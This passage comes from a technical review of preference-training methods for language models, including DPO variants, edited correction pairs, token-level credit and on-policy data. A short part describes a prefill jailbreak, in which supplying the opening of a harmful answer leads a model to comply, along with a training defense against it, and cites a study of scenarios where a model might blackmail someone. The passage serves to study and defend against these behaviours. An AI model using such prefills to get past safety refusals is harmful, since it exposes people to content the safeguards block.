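|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| The correct steps before the error | 31 | 0.0726% |
| The correct steps and the error | 29 | 0.0713% |
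| The correct steps and a correction proposed without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| The correct steps and a correction proposed with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

The success rates don't match the stated 32 attempts per problem. Solving 29 of the 334 problems even once would mean a rate of at least 0.27%. The three lowest rates would fit 128 attempts. In that case, the model solved nearly all of the problems counted in the first three rows exactly once, and the differences between those rows could easily be chance. The rise from 0.0713% to 1.56% is far too large to be chance.

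Removing the error barely helped because the model was already very unlikely to succeed before making it. Its chance of success was 0.0726% before the error and 0.0713% after it, so the error had an advantage of about −0.001 percentage points. When the model tried again, it was likely to make the same mistake or another one later. Finding the error showed the researchers where to intervene, but the improvement came from the correction, which had an advantage of about +1.49 percentage points.

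The same figures show that the model would rarely have found that step alone. If a step as good as the correction leads to success 1.56% of the time and attempts from the prefix succeed 0.0726% of the time, the model writes such a step in at most about 5% of its attempts on average. Step-DPO's retries would have found a chosen step for at most 31 of these problems, and only one successful attempt would have supported each of those steps.

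The model solved 31 problems when it continued from the correct steps before the error, fewer than the 40 it solved from scratch. This strengthens the suspicion that Liu and colleagues' successes from correct prefixes came largely from making more attempts.

Most of the correction's benefit depends on the reference solution. Compared with continuing from the error, the model's corrections multiplied the success rate by 22 when it had the reference and by 2.4 when it didn't. The reference may help the model find the error, but it may also supply an idea the model wouldn't have had, such as a useful substitution, which the ban on final answers doesn't prevent. The gain therefore partly reflects information carried over from the reference, and the experiment doesn't separate this from better error-finding.

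A plain hint can also pass on that information. One test used 176 problems that the model couldn't solve even with a hint from the first third of the reference solution. When the model continued from the correct prefix, it solved 11 with the hint, 18 with a correction and 25 with both. The correction seems to help more than a general hint, perhaps because it addresses the point where the attempt went wrong. More than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, well beyond what an opening hint would cover.

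### Which parts of the corrected attempt to train on

*InT* then fine-tuned the model to imitate these corrections. This stage uses no rejected responses, so the wrong step becomes less likely only as the correction becomes more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO follows.

They compared several versions of the fine-tuning on 235 problems. The best version trains on the prefix and the correction, leaves out the new suffix, and uses only corrections from which at least one continuation reached the right answer. Each of the other rows changes one of these choices.

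| Fine-tuning data | Problems solved | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction, filtered by success | 202 | 7.71% |
| Without the filter | 196 | 5.06% |
| Without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| With the new suffix added | 111 | 2.31% |

The result for the prefix differs from what DPO would do, since a shared prefix cancels in a preference pair. The researchers' explanation is that a model that doesn't learn the prefix may begin the solution differently and make different errors, so the correction no longer applies. Part of the effect could be that the model memorizes a path to the point where the correction applies. Single-step DPO would need a different remedy, such as preference pairs at many different prefixes.

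Adding the suffix cut the number of solved problems almost in half. The researchers attribute this to reduced exploration, because a model that learns one complete solution to each problem may try fewer alternatives later. The model had written each suffix as a continuation of the correction, and each had reached the right answer, so even a suffix that follows from the correction can do harm. The result doesn't show whether an incoherent suffix, like the one in the spliced train response, also harms training.

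Having more tokens to imitate can't by itself explain the harm either, because a long prefix also reduces the correction's share of the training text, yet including the prefix helped. Another possible explanation is that the suffixes contain faulty reasoning, which the model would learn by imitating them. On problems this hard, successful attempts are often lucky and, as the ProcessBench annotations showed, may well contain faulty steps. Checking the suffixes and training only on those without errors would help decide between the two explanations.

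After reinforcement learning, the model's score on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench rose from 11.68% to 25.62%. Reinforcement learning without the corrections reached 23.46%, so the corrections account for only about 2 of the 14 points gained. The average across all four test benchmarks was 34.9% with the corrections and 32.0% without them.

A version in which the model rewrote its entire failed solution, also with access to the reference, averaged 28.7%. Because the same model wrote both kinds of correction from the same information, the comparison suggests that changing one step is better than rewriting everything, at least for imitation before reinforcement learning. The whole rewrite did slightly better on one of the four benchmarks, with 36.7% against 36.2%.

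### Lucky successes and selected cases

All the methods that use a new suffix as a test assume that a suffix's success is evidence that its steps are sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the difficulty of the problem. In the train example, if the policy samples many continuations from "60×3=180" and the trainer keeps the successful ones, only about 2% of those will contain the wrong multiplication. On a hard problem, a sound step might lead to success 2% of the time and a flawed one 1%. If the policy writes both equally often, a third of the successful continuations will begin with the flawed step, and a trainer who picks one of those will reward the flaw.

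More continuations reduce this risk, but the compute required grows quickly. Distinguishing a success rate of 2% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 continuations from each step. Having a person or a judge model check the chosen step, as Step-DPO recommends, would probably take fewer resources, provided the judge can follow the mathematics.

The success filter in *InT* has a similar weakness, in that passing it is only weak evidence that a particular correction was good. Of 4,048 hard problems, 1,076 (27%) had a correction that led to at least one success in 32 continuations. If every correction had the same 1% chance of success on each continuation, about 28% would have passed the filter by luck. The real corrections surely differ in quality, and the filter did improve the fine-tuned model, though only by 6 problems out of 235.

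Filtering also changes which problems the policy learns from. The 73% of problems that dropped out include those with bad corrections and those with good corrections that the model couldn't follow through to the end. Step-DPO also gets no pair from a problem if every retry fails, even if the original error was clear. A good correction on such a problem could still go into a single-step pair if a person or a judge model labeled it.

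## Edited text that the model would not have written

People use the word "incoherent" for at least three faults in an edited response. A correction may fit badly with the text around it, because it contradicts that text or changes style abruptly, or it may be off-policy, meaning that the policy gives it a very low probability.

### Contradictions, changes of style and unlikely text

Each of these faults can occur without the other two.

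| Text | Contradiction? | Change of style? | Unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in May 1950. In January 1975, aged 25, she published her first novel." | Yes, she was 24 | No | No |
| "180+80=260, so the distance is 260 km. Hope this helps!" | No | Yes | No |
| "She was born in May 1950 in Tartu, where her father repaired clocks." | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, subtracting the years gives 25, a mistake that a policy could easily make. In the second, the chatty ending is abrupt, but many chat models write such endings. In the third, the details may be true and fit the rest of the biography, but a policy that was never trained on text about this woman cannot predict them. The spliced train pair has a contradiction and an unlikely "90", with no change of style.

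von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, introduced similar faults separately. They took correct reasoning by nine open-weight models, changed it at one of five points, deleted everything after the change and let the same model continue. One change added a wrong step, another replaced a step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, and a third paraphrased the reasoning so far.

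The models usually reached the right answer even after a wrong step. Irrelevant text could make the remaining reasoning more than three times as long. Paraphrasing made the reasoning shorter but less accurate, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". A change of style can therefore reduce accuracy even when the content stays the same. However, the paraphrase rewrote all the earlier reasoning, while the other changes affected one step, so the experiment doesn't show that style matters more than truth. It also used only problems that every model had already solved, and it tested how models continue from altered text, not how training on that text affects them.

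### OPA-DPO: making corrections likely before DPO

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO fails to learn corrections because they have low probability under the policy. Their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), trains the policy to imitate the corrections before applying DPO.

The policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers 4,800 prompts about pictures. GPT-4V receives each answer with the picture and a reference answer. Yang and colleagues call the reference answer the ground truth, but it comes from an existing preference dataset and can contain errors. GPT-4V scores each sentence of the policy's answer for accuracy and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the policy for two epochs on the corrected and reference answers. The fine-tuned model serves as both the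 starting point and the reference policy for DPO, which treats the corrected and reference answers as chosen and the policy's original answer as rejected.

The DPO stage also adds two loss terms. One trains the model to assign a higher probability to a good answer when the picture is intact than when 30% of its pixels are masked. The other discourages any fall in the probability of the chosen answers.

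Correcting one sentence at a time can leave neighboring sentences that don't fit together. In a published example, the policy's answer mentions a potted plant and then a vase that "can also be seen". GPT-4V changes the plant to a vase with flowers on the mantelpiece but keeps "also" in the next sentence, so the corrected answer seems to describe two vases. GPT-4V's own description of the picture mentions only one.

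Yang and colleagues tested the models on AMBER, a set of 1,004 pictures with annotated objects. The hallucination rate is the percentage of descriptions that mention something absent from the picture, and coverage is the percentage of annotated objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
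| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO works well. On the 7B model, though, the two stages look nearly additive, since DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 points starting from the original model and by 11.6 starting from the fine-tuned one. If DPO could hardly learn from unlikely corrections, it should have done much worse without the fine-tuning. The 13B model supports the argument better, because DPO lowered its rate by 4.3 points alone and by 8.6 after fine-tuning.

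Giving some sentences more weight in the loss made less difference. Without the weights for inaccurate sentences and for errors in reading the picture, the 7B model's hallucination rate was 12.6%, or about ten more descriptions out of 1,004 than with them. The weights were supposed to focus training on errors, but the published table gives fully accurate sentences a weight of 2.5 and completely wrong ones a weight of 1. Either the table is misprinted or the method emphasized sentences that needed no correction.

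Coverage rose after fine-tuning and fell only with DPO, so fine-tuning did not cause the loss. Microsoft Research's *OPA-DPO*, a shorter account of the method, describes the trained models as conservative. In one example, the model describes three people walking through a field but leaves out the trees around them. The 7B model mentioned about 7% fewer of the annotated objects than before training, while its hallucination rate fell by two thirds, so it seems to have dropped mainly the details it was getting wrong.

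### Does a low probability prevent learning?

Yang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that DPO can never learn a response whose probability under the reference policy is near zero. The RLHF objective penalizes drift from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. This divergence is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

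The conclusion holds at exactly zero, but a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability. The formula for the ideal policy, in which the reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows what happens to small ones. Suppose a correct and a wrong token compete for one position, the correct one earns 1 more unit of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If $q$ is the correct token's reference probability, then

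$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{correct})}{\pi^*(\text{wrong})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{1/0.1}, \qquad e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

A correct token with a reference probability of 0.001 ends up at 0.96 under the ideal policy. One that starts at 1 in 22,000 reaches 0.5, and one that starts at 1 in a million reaches only 0.02. The limit is gradual, and many one-word corrections will be well above it. A correction made of several unlikely words reaches it sooner. Four tokens with a probability of 0.05 each have a joint probability of about 6 in a million, which would rise to only 0.12. In practice DPO can go further, because a pair that is always labeled the same way does not bound the reward gap.

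Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's updates vanish because one step on an unlikely chosen response makes its implicit reward so large that the factor $\sigma(-m)$ falls to almost zero. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument, reasoning that the implicit reward divides by a reference probability close to zero. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the ratio of their probabilities starts at 1, however small both are.

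For a small edit, the factor cannot shrink much. Raising one token's probability from 0.001 to 1 adds 6.9 to the log ratio and therefore 0.69 to the margin. If nothing else changed, the factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and by then the policy would have learned the correction completely. The factor can shrink much more for a long answer by another model. If 100 tokens have an average log probability of −5, raising the average to −4.5 adds 5 to the margin, which cuts the factor to 0.007. DPO then almost stops learning from that answer, although the policy is still very unlikely to write it.

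The argument is therefore stronger for the reference answers in OPA-DPO than for the minimal corrections. The fine-tuning stage trained on both, and the published tests don't separate their effects. Fine-tuning also trains the policy on good answers, which could help for reasons unrelated to probability. A better control would fine-tune the policy on good answers to other prompts, then run DPO on the same corrected pairs.

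Yang and colleagues also measured probabilities directly, on 200 responses that GPT-4V had changed substantially. The average log probability per token hardly moved after DPO alone but rose clearly after fine-tuning followed by DPO. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the change. For the 7B model, the KL divergence on the same responses, averaged over tokens, was 0.276 between the original and fine-tuned policies, but only 0.025 between the fine-tuned policy and the one after DPO. DPO alone had moved the original model 0.039, so it made even less difference to these probabilities once the corrections had become likely. DPO's small effect might be due to its learning rate, which was a twentieth of the one for fine-tuning. DPO alone still removed a third of the hallucinations, so the policy can learn to avoid a false statement without becoming much more likely to write the editor's version.

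HSA-DPO, a rival method in the same comparison, gives another reason for doubt. It trains on AI-corrected pairs, which Yang and colleagues class as off-policy, yet its published hallucination rate for the 13B model is 13.4%, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. HSA-DPO used 8,000 examples, so the fine-tuning may have made learning more efficient, but it wasn't necessary for a low rate.

Weak learning may instead come from the effect of the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely token concentrates the remaining probability on the tokens that were already most likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. By the logit formula given earlier, the pushes on their logits are +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. If the logits change by exactly these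 amounts, the middle token's probability falls from 0.09 to about 0.04, even though its logit rose.

The push from the chosen response cancels the squeezing effect at the edited position, but cancels it only partly in the suffix. The squeezing effect is therefore a better reason to worry about the text after an edit than about a correction the model was unlikely to write.

### When a policy's own answers make better data

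Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy pairs for several models in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, an ICLR 2026 paper. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, and one preference model labeled all the pairs. The table shows changes in the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points. The last column is the share of comparisons, made before that round of training, in which the preference model chose the policy's own answer over an UltraFeedback answer.

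| Policy | Win rate before | UltraFeedback answers | Its own answers | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on UltraFeedback answers | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by the stage a policy has reached. A weak policy first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and it benefits from its own samples only once they are good. The researchers use the last column to decide which stage a policy is in, and it correctly predicted which data would work better in nearly all of their tests. An exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its answers won 58% of comparisons, but UltraFeedback answers still improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own.

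Since this test measures whose answers are better, much of the apparent advantage of on-policy data may come from higher-quality answers. One control suggests that quality doesn't explain all of it. In Zephyr's second round, answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but still off-policy, raised the win rate by 8.6 points, while Zephyr's own answers raised it by 12.5.

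*CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, also found that on-policy data worked better. EuroLLM-9B improved in most settings when trained on pairs of its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from pairs written by a different model. The study attributes the difference to which model wrote the data, but the other model had 3 billion parameters, so the quality of its answers may also have contributed.

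Edited pairs fall between these two kinds of data, because the rejected response is the policy's own and the chosen one is partly someone else's. Pan and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which the chosen answers were fixed and high-quality and the rejected answers were sampled from the policy as it trained. They show that with a small $\beta$, DPO on such pairs is almost the same as imitating the chosen answers. On UltraFeedback, this kind of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation. The result may not carry over to edited pairs, because the contrast between two nearly identical texts is what they add to imitation.

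Even a little on-policy data can help if the chosen answers are good. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. With poor chosen answers, the gain was only about 2 points.

The theory in Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, points to another advantage of on-policy data: the policy can write new pairs after each update. In a simplified model, they measure how well the sampled responses cover the differences that matter to the ideal policy. If $C$ is this coverage cost, which is higher when coverage is worse, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains, the number of pairs needed grows roughly as

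$$\underbrace{C \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{new pairs after each update}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{C / \varepsilon^2}_{\text{one fixed set of pairs}}$$

For an error of 0.1, leaving out constants, these are 2.3$C$ and 100$C$. The fixed set in this comparison comes from the starting policy, so its text is fully on-policy when training begins. It is inefficient because it never changes. An expert's corrections can lower $C$ by including good responses that the starting policy would rarely sample, and Kim and colleagues prove that well-designed sampling can remove the dependence on coverage and reach the target in two rounds. Their theory is therefore a reason to prefer new corrections of the current policy's mistakes to old ones, but not a reason to avoid corrections in general.

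### How much outside text a policy can use

*MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between text that a policy is likely to sample and text that it can still learn from. The method uses reinforcement learning with corrections inserted into the policy's own attempts. On mathematics problems, the policy writes 512 tokens at a time, and a judge model reviews each part, up to four times per attempt. If the judge finds a wrong step, it deletes that step and everything after it and writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and the policy continues from there.

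Chen and colleagues assume that the best next token always has a probability of at least $\nu$. Correcting $N$ tokens can then produce a successful response up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times less likely than the rarest one the policy could be expected to sample. If $\nu$ is 0.01, correcting three tokens can make the response up to a million times less likely. Short corrections can reach solutions that the policy would never find by itself, but long ones can produce responses that it cannot learn. This is a worst case, because most tokens in a fluent correction have a probability well above 0.01.

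The method beat the best competing method by up to 9.44 percentage points on mathematics and programming tests with two small Qwen3 models. It worked best with a moderate amount of correction. Chen and colleagues switch the judge off after an initial phase because the policy needs less help as it improves and the judge sometimes introduces errors.

One version of the method handles unlikely corrections by changing the reference point. The loss pushes the log ratio between the new policy and the current one toward a particular value, so a token that starts with a log probability of −9 has a target close to −9. Chen and colleagues replace the starting value of inserted tokens with a constant. If the constant is −1, the target for the same token is 8 higher. OPA-DPO has a similar effect by training the model until the corrections are likely, but this takes an extra stage and changes the policy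 in other ways.

### Scoring the old suffix

An editor can split the suffix ratio from the section on credit into a score for each token, which compares its log probability after the corrected segment and after the original:

$$d_t = \log \pi(v_t \mid u, z^+, v_{<t}) - \log \pi(v_t \mid u, z^-, v_{<t})$$

In the spliced train response, the probability of "90" falls from 0.95 to 0.01, so $d_t$ is about −4.6 there. $d_t$ is close to zero for the "270" that follows, because "180+90=" comes just before it in both versions.

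The average over the suffix is a poor summary because it dilutes an isolated conflict. If "90" were the only conflict in a suffix of 60 tokens, the average would be −0.08. The lowest value is more useful, and its position shows where to cut the old text and generate a new ending. To avoid rejecting suffixes over a harmless change of wording, the editor can also score the suffix after a paraphrase of the original segment. A drop would then count as a conflict only if it were much larger than the drop caused by the paraphrase.

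Robinson (2026), in *Causal Edit Serialization*, ran a related test on models that write edits as short programs, with instructions such as "replace tokens 12 to 15". The program comes after the text, and the faulty original stays in the context. Robinson damaged passages from 540 documents, then supplied a correct repair program, an empty program, or a sham program of the same type and size that left the passage wrong. In each case, the model scored the next 128 tokens of the undamaged document.

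With the correct repair, the average log probability per token was 0.0212 higher than with the empty program, but only 0.0064 higher than with the sham. About 70% of the gain therefore came from having any edit there at all. Over 128 tokens, the 0.0064 difference makes the true continuation about 2.3 times as likely as it is with the sham. The correct repair beat the sham in 57.8% of documents, so the model used the content of the repair, but not strongly.

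This differs from a spliced pair because the model can still see the error and because the suffix belongs to the correct version of the text, whereas the old suffix in a spliced pair was written to follow the error. A comparison of undamaged and damaged passages, both with an empty program, is closer to the test that an editor needs, and it showed a difference of only about 0.008 per token. Ordinary prose evidently depends little on any one short span some distance back. This helps splicing, but it means that the test has to focus on a few sensitive words. Robinson also damaged the text at random and scored only text that began at least 16 tokens after the damage. Changing a number that the next line uses should have a much larger effect.

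A suffix can pass the test and still be false. Suppose the train response continues, "so the average speed is 50 km/h." The train covers 260 km in 5 hours, so the correct answer is 52 km/h, but averaging 60 and 40 is a common mistake. A weak policy might give "50" a high probability after either version of the multiplication. The scores would then show no conflict, because the mistake is unrelated to the edit. Finding it takes an answer checker or a judge.

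The test can also miss a conflict if the correction has little effect on the policy. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had almost no effect on what the model did. Sentences with a chosen meaning had larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point. An editor could likewise sample from the policy until it states the corrected fact in its own words. SENTINEL's results also support this approach, since its pairs worked less well after GPT-4 reworded them.

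### Mistakes followed by corrections

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems with deliberately inconsistent solutions. They inserted wrong steps, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. These models solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free data, and they rarely made the inserted kind of mistake on new problems. Lightly fine-tuning a model on such data after it had seen only perfect solutions did not give the same benefit.

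Qi, Panda and colleagues applied a similar idea to safety in the same year, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that normally refused a harmful request often complied if an attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. They therefore trained on responses that begin with part of a harmful answer and then change to a refusal. Only the refusal was a training target, so the model learned to change to a refusal without learning to produce the harmful opening. This made attacks with a supplied opening much less successful.

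By 2026, reasoning models could often recover from inserted errors without training data designed for this purpose. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, models tended to express doubt after an inserted error and then correct themselves, though less reliably when the error came early. But the wrong steps came from a different model. Since foreign text had only a small effect in *Thought Branches*, a model may dismiss another model's mistakes more easily than its own.

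This data differs from a spliced pair in the order of its text. In a recovery, the mistake comes first, then a sign such as "wait", then the correction. The spliced train response follows a correct step with a line that relies on the mistake, with no sign that anything has changed, so imitating it would teach a policy to abandon correct work.

A preference pair can also teach a model to recover from a mistake. Both responses would begin "60×3=180, 40×2=90". The chosen one would continue "Wait, 40×2 is 80", and the rejected one "180+90=270". Because the mistake is in the shared prefix, DPO doesn't directly encourage it. SENTINEL's poor results with hallucinated prefixes aren't evidence against such pairs, because its chosen sentences avoided a new error but never corrected the old one. Editors who tidy up a model's reasoning should be careful about deleting phrases like "wait" and "let me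 check" from chosen responses, since this could train the policy to stop checking its work.

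## Token-level weighting in DPO without edits

Editing controls where two responses differ. A trainer can instead leave both responses as written and change how much each token counts in the loss, as Full-Step-DPO does with whole steps. This can't introduce contradictions into the text, but the trainer has to choose the weights. Several methods base them on the rewards that DPO itself assigns to tokens.

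### The token rewards in DPO

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives what each term in that sum would equal if DPO reached its optimal policy.

Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for writing token $a$ after prefix $s$, and let $s'$ be the prefix with $a$ added. The optimal soft value $V^*(s)$ is the most that any policy can expect to earn from $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. It is zero once the response has ended. Before that,

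$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a)+V^*(s'))/\beta}$$

The ideal policy tilts each of the reference policy's choices towards tokens with a high reward or a promising continuation:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Dividing by the reference probability, taking logs and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

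At the optimum, a token's implicit reward is its own reward plus the change in soft value. This is a TD error with soft values in place of ordinary ones, so the changes in value telescope when summed. Over a whole response, the implicit rewards add up to the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt, and that soft value cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

Soft values can place the blame differently from ordinary values. Suppose the reference policy is the weaker policy from the train example, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. If the reference policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, the soft value of that prefix is $\beta \log(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta})$. The failed response then gets these credits:

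| Kind of credit | 60×3=180 | 40×2=90 | 180+90=270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD error | +0.05 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Ideal implicit reward, $\beta = 1$ | +0.04 | −0.67 | −0.08 |
| Ideal implicit reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | +0.01 | −0.26 | −0.70 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, most of the blame moves to the last line. The reference policy recovers from the wrong product only 5% of the time, but the ideal policy would recover 99.9% of the time, so for the ideal policy the wrong product is a small setback and failing to correct it is the serious mistake. A policy partway through training may still rarely recover, so the ordinary TD errors describe its problem better.

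### Different token rewards with the same total

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that certain changes to a reward never change the best policy. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each prefix a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each token:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based reward shaping. If the potential is zero at the start and end of a response, the additions cancel, so the total reward stays the same.

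Suppose the question is how far a train goes in 2 hours at 40 km/h, and each answer has two tokens, a number and a unit. Grader A rewards the number. Grader B gives the whole reward at the end of the answer, on the unit.

| Answer | Grader A: number, unit | Grader B: number, unit | Total from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80 km" | +1, 0 | 0, +1 | +1 |
| "90 km" | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −1 |

A potential of −1 after "80" and +1 after "90" turns grader A's rewards into grader B's. Both graders produce the same preferences between whole answers, so we can't use such labels to tell the graders apart, however many we collect.

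DPO's ideal implicit rewards would also be the same for both graders. If the reference policy always writes "km" after either number, the ideal policy must do so too. The log ratio for "km" is then zero, so the whole difference in implicit reward comes from the number. This is sensible, but it follows from the reference policy's probabilities, not from any evidence about which token a grader cared about.

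Actual training also stops short of the ideal policy and uses a limited set of pairs. The loss depends only on each response's total reward, so a policy could lower it partly by making "km" less likely after "90". A map of implicit rewards therefore shows where training changed the policy's probabilities, but doesn't prove that the credit is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues claim only that DPO performs "some type of credit assignment". *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on writing database queries, concludes that DPO can distribute the reward to key tokens "to some extent". This presumably happens because many pairs share a pattern. If correct products appear in chosen responses with varied wording, changing the predictions for products lowers the loss on more pairs than changing those for any one phrase.

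### Controlling drift at every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a different problem. On film reviews, they found that DPO drifted from the reference policy much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, gives each token the score

$$s_t = \beta\, \rho_t + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)_t$$

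Here $\rho_t$ is the token's log ratio of policy to reference probability, and the KL divergence covers the whole next-token distribution at position $t$. It equals minus the average log ratio of the tokens that the reference policy would write there, so TDPO in effect compares each token with its alternatives. Suppose training raises "80" from 0.7 to 0.95 and lowers "90" from 0.3 to 0.05. Their log ratios are 0.31 and −1.79, with an average of −0.32 under the reference policy. In units of $\beta$, the scores are therefore 0.63 and −1.47. The loss of the first version, TDPO$_1$, is

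$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in y_w} s_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} s_t\Big)$$

All the scores have equal weight in this sum. TDPO regulates drift at each token, but it doesn't estimate which tokens made one response better.

Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances following preferences and varying the output better than DPO does. Later comparisons on chat tests are less favourable to TDPO. For *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same pairs with each method and tuned the settings. DPO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 47.0%, and the two versions of TDPO reached 45.4% and 43.2%. *TGDPO* (2025) found TDPO's results very close to DPO's.

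### Contrasting models and prompts

Another group of methods compares the probabilities that a better and a worse model give to each token. TIS-DPO uses two contrasting language models. cDPO applies the idea to reasoning, with one model fine-tuned on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, to find the critical tokens in a failed solution. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, show that TIS-DPO fits a general form of DPO. Its margin multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight $w_t$ and includes a correction for weighted drift. Leaving out that correction, the margin is

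$$m = \beta\, \Big(\sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\, \rho_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\, \rho_t\Big)$$

T-REG needs only one model and two prompts. The reference policy reads a finished answer with an instruction to rewrite it as a better one, then with an instruction to make it worse. After each prompt, it scores the tokens of the original answer. If a token has probability $p_b$ after the first prompt and $p_w$ after the second, its reward is

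$$\hat r_t = \frac{p_b}{p_b + p_w} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If the wrong "90" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45, it gets a reward of −0.4. T-REG then adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\sigma(-m) \sum_{t \in y_w,\, y_l} \beta\, \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training treats the factor $\sigma(-m)$ as a constant. Since the same factor appears in the DPO gradient, the added term only rescales each token's contribution to that gradient. The contribution is multiplied by $1+\alpha \hat r_t$ for tokens in the chosen response and by $1-\alpha \hat r_t$ for tokens in the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so these weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25.

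T-REG's weighting is mild, but it raised the Llama model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 47.0% to 50.8% and its Arena-Hard win rate from 35.9% to 40.3%. The gains on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 points.

One ablation kept the added term but took the token rewards from a DPO-trained model instead of the two contrasting prompts. The Llama model then scored 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.9% on Arena-Hard, so the prompts account for most of the gain on Arena-Hard but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

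### Scores for sentences and adaptive segments

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, had GPT-4o score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. If one response has fewer sentences than the other, let $N$ be that smaller number. The method takes the $N$ best sentences from the chosen response and the $N$ worst from the rejected one, and pairs them up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, q_{w,k}\, \rho(z_{w,k}) - \beta\, q_{l,k}\, \rho(z_{l,k})\big)$$

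Here $z_{w,k}$ and $z_{l,k}$ are the paired sentences, $\rho$ is a sentence's log ratio given the text before it, and $q$ is a weight based on the sentence's scores.

A version called 1D-DPO uses only the helpfulness scores, so it is closer to a test of sentence-level feedback alone. The table gives win rates for DPO and both versions, which were trained on the same prompts and responses.

| Model and test | DPO | 1D-DPO | 2D-DPO |
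|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 29.1 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | 29.4 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
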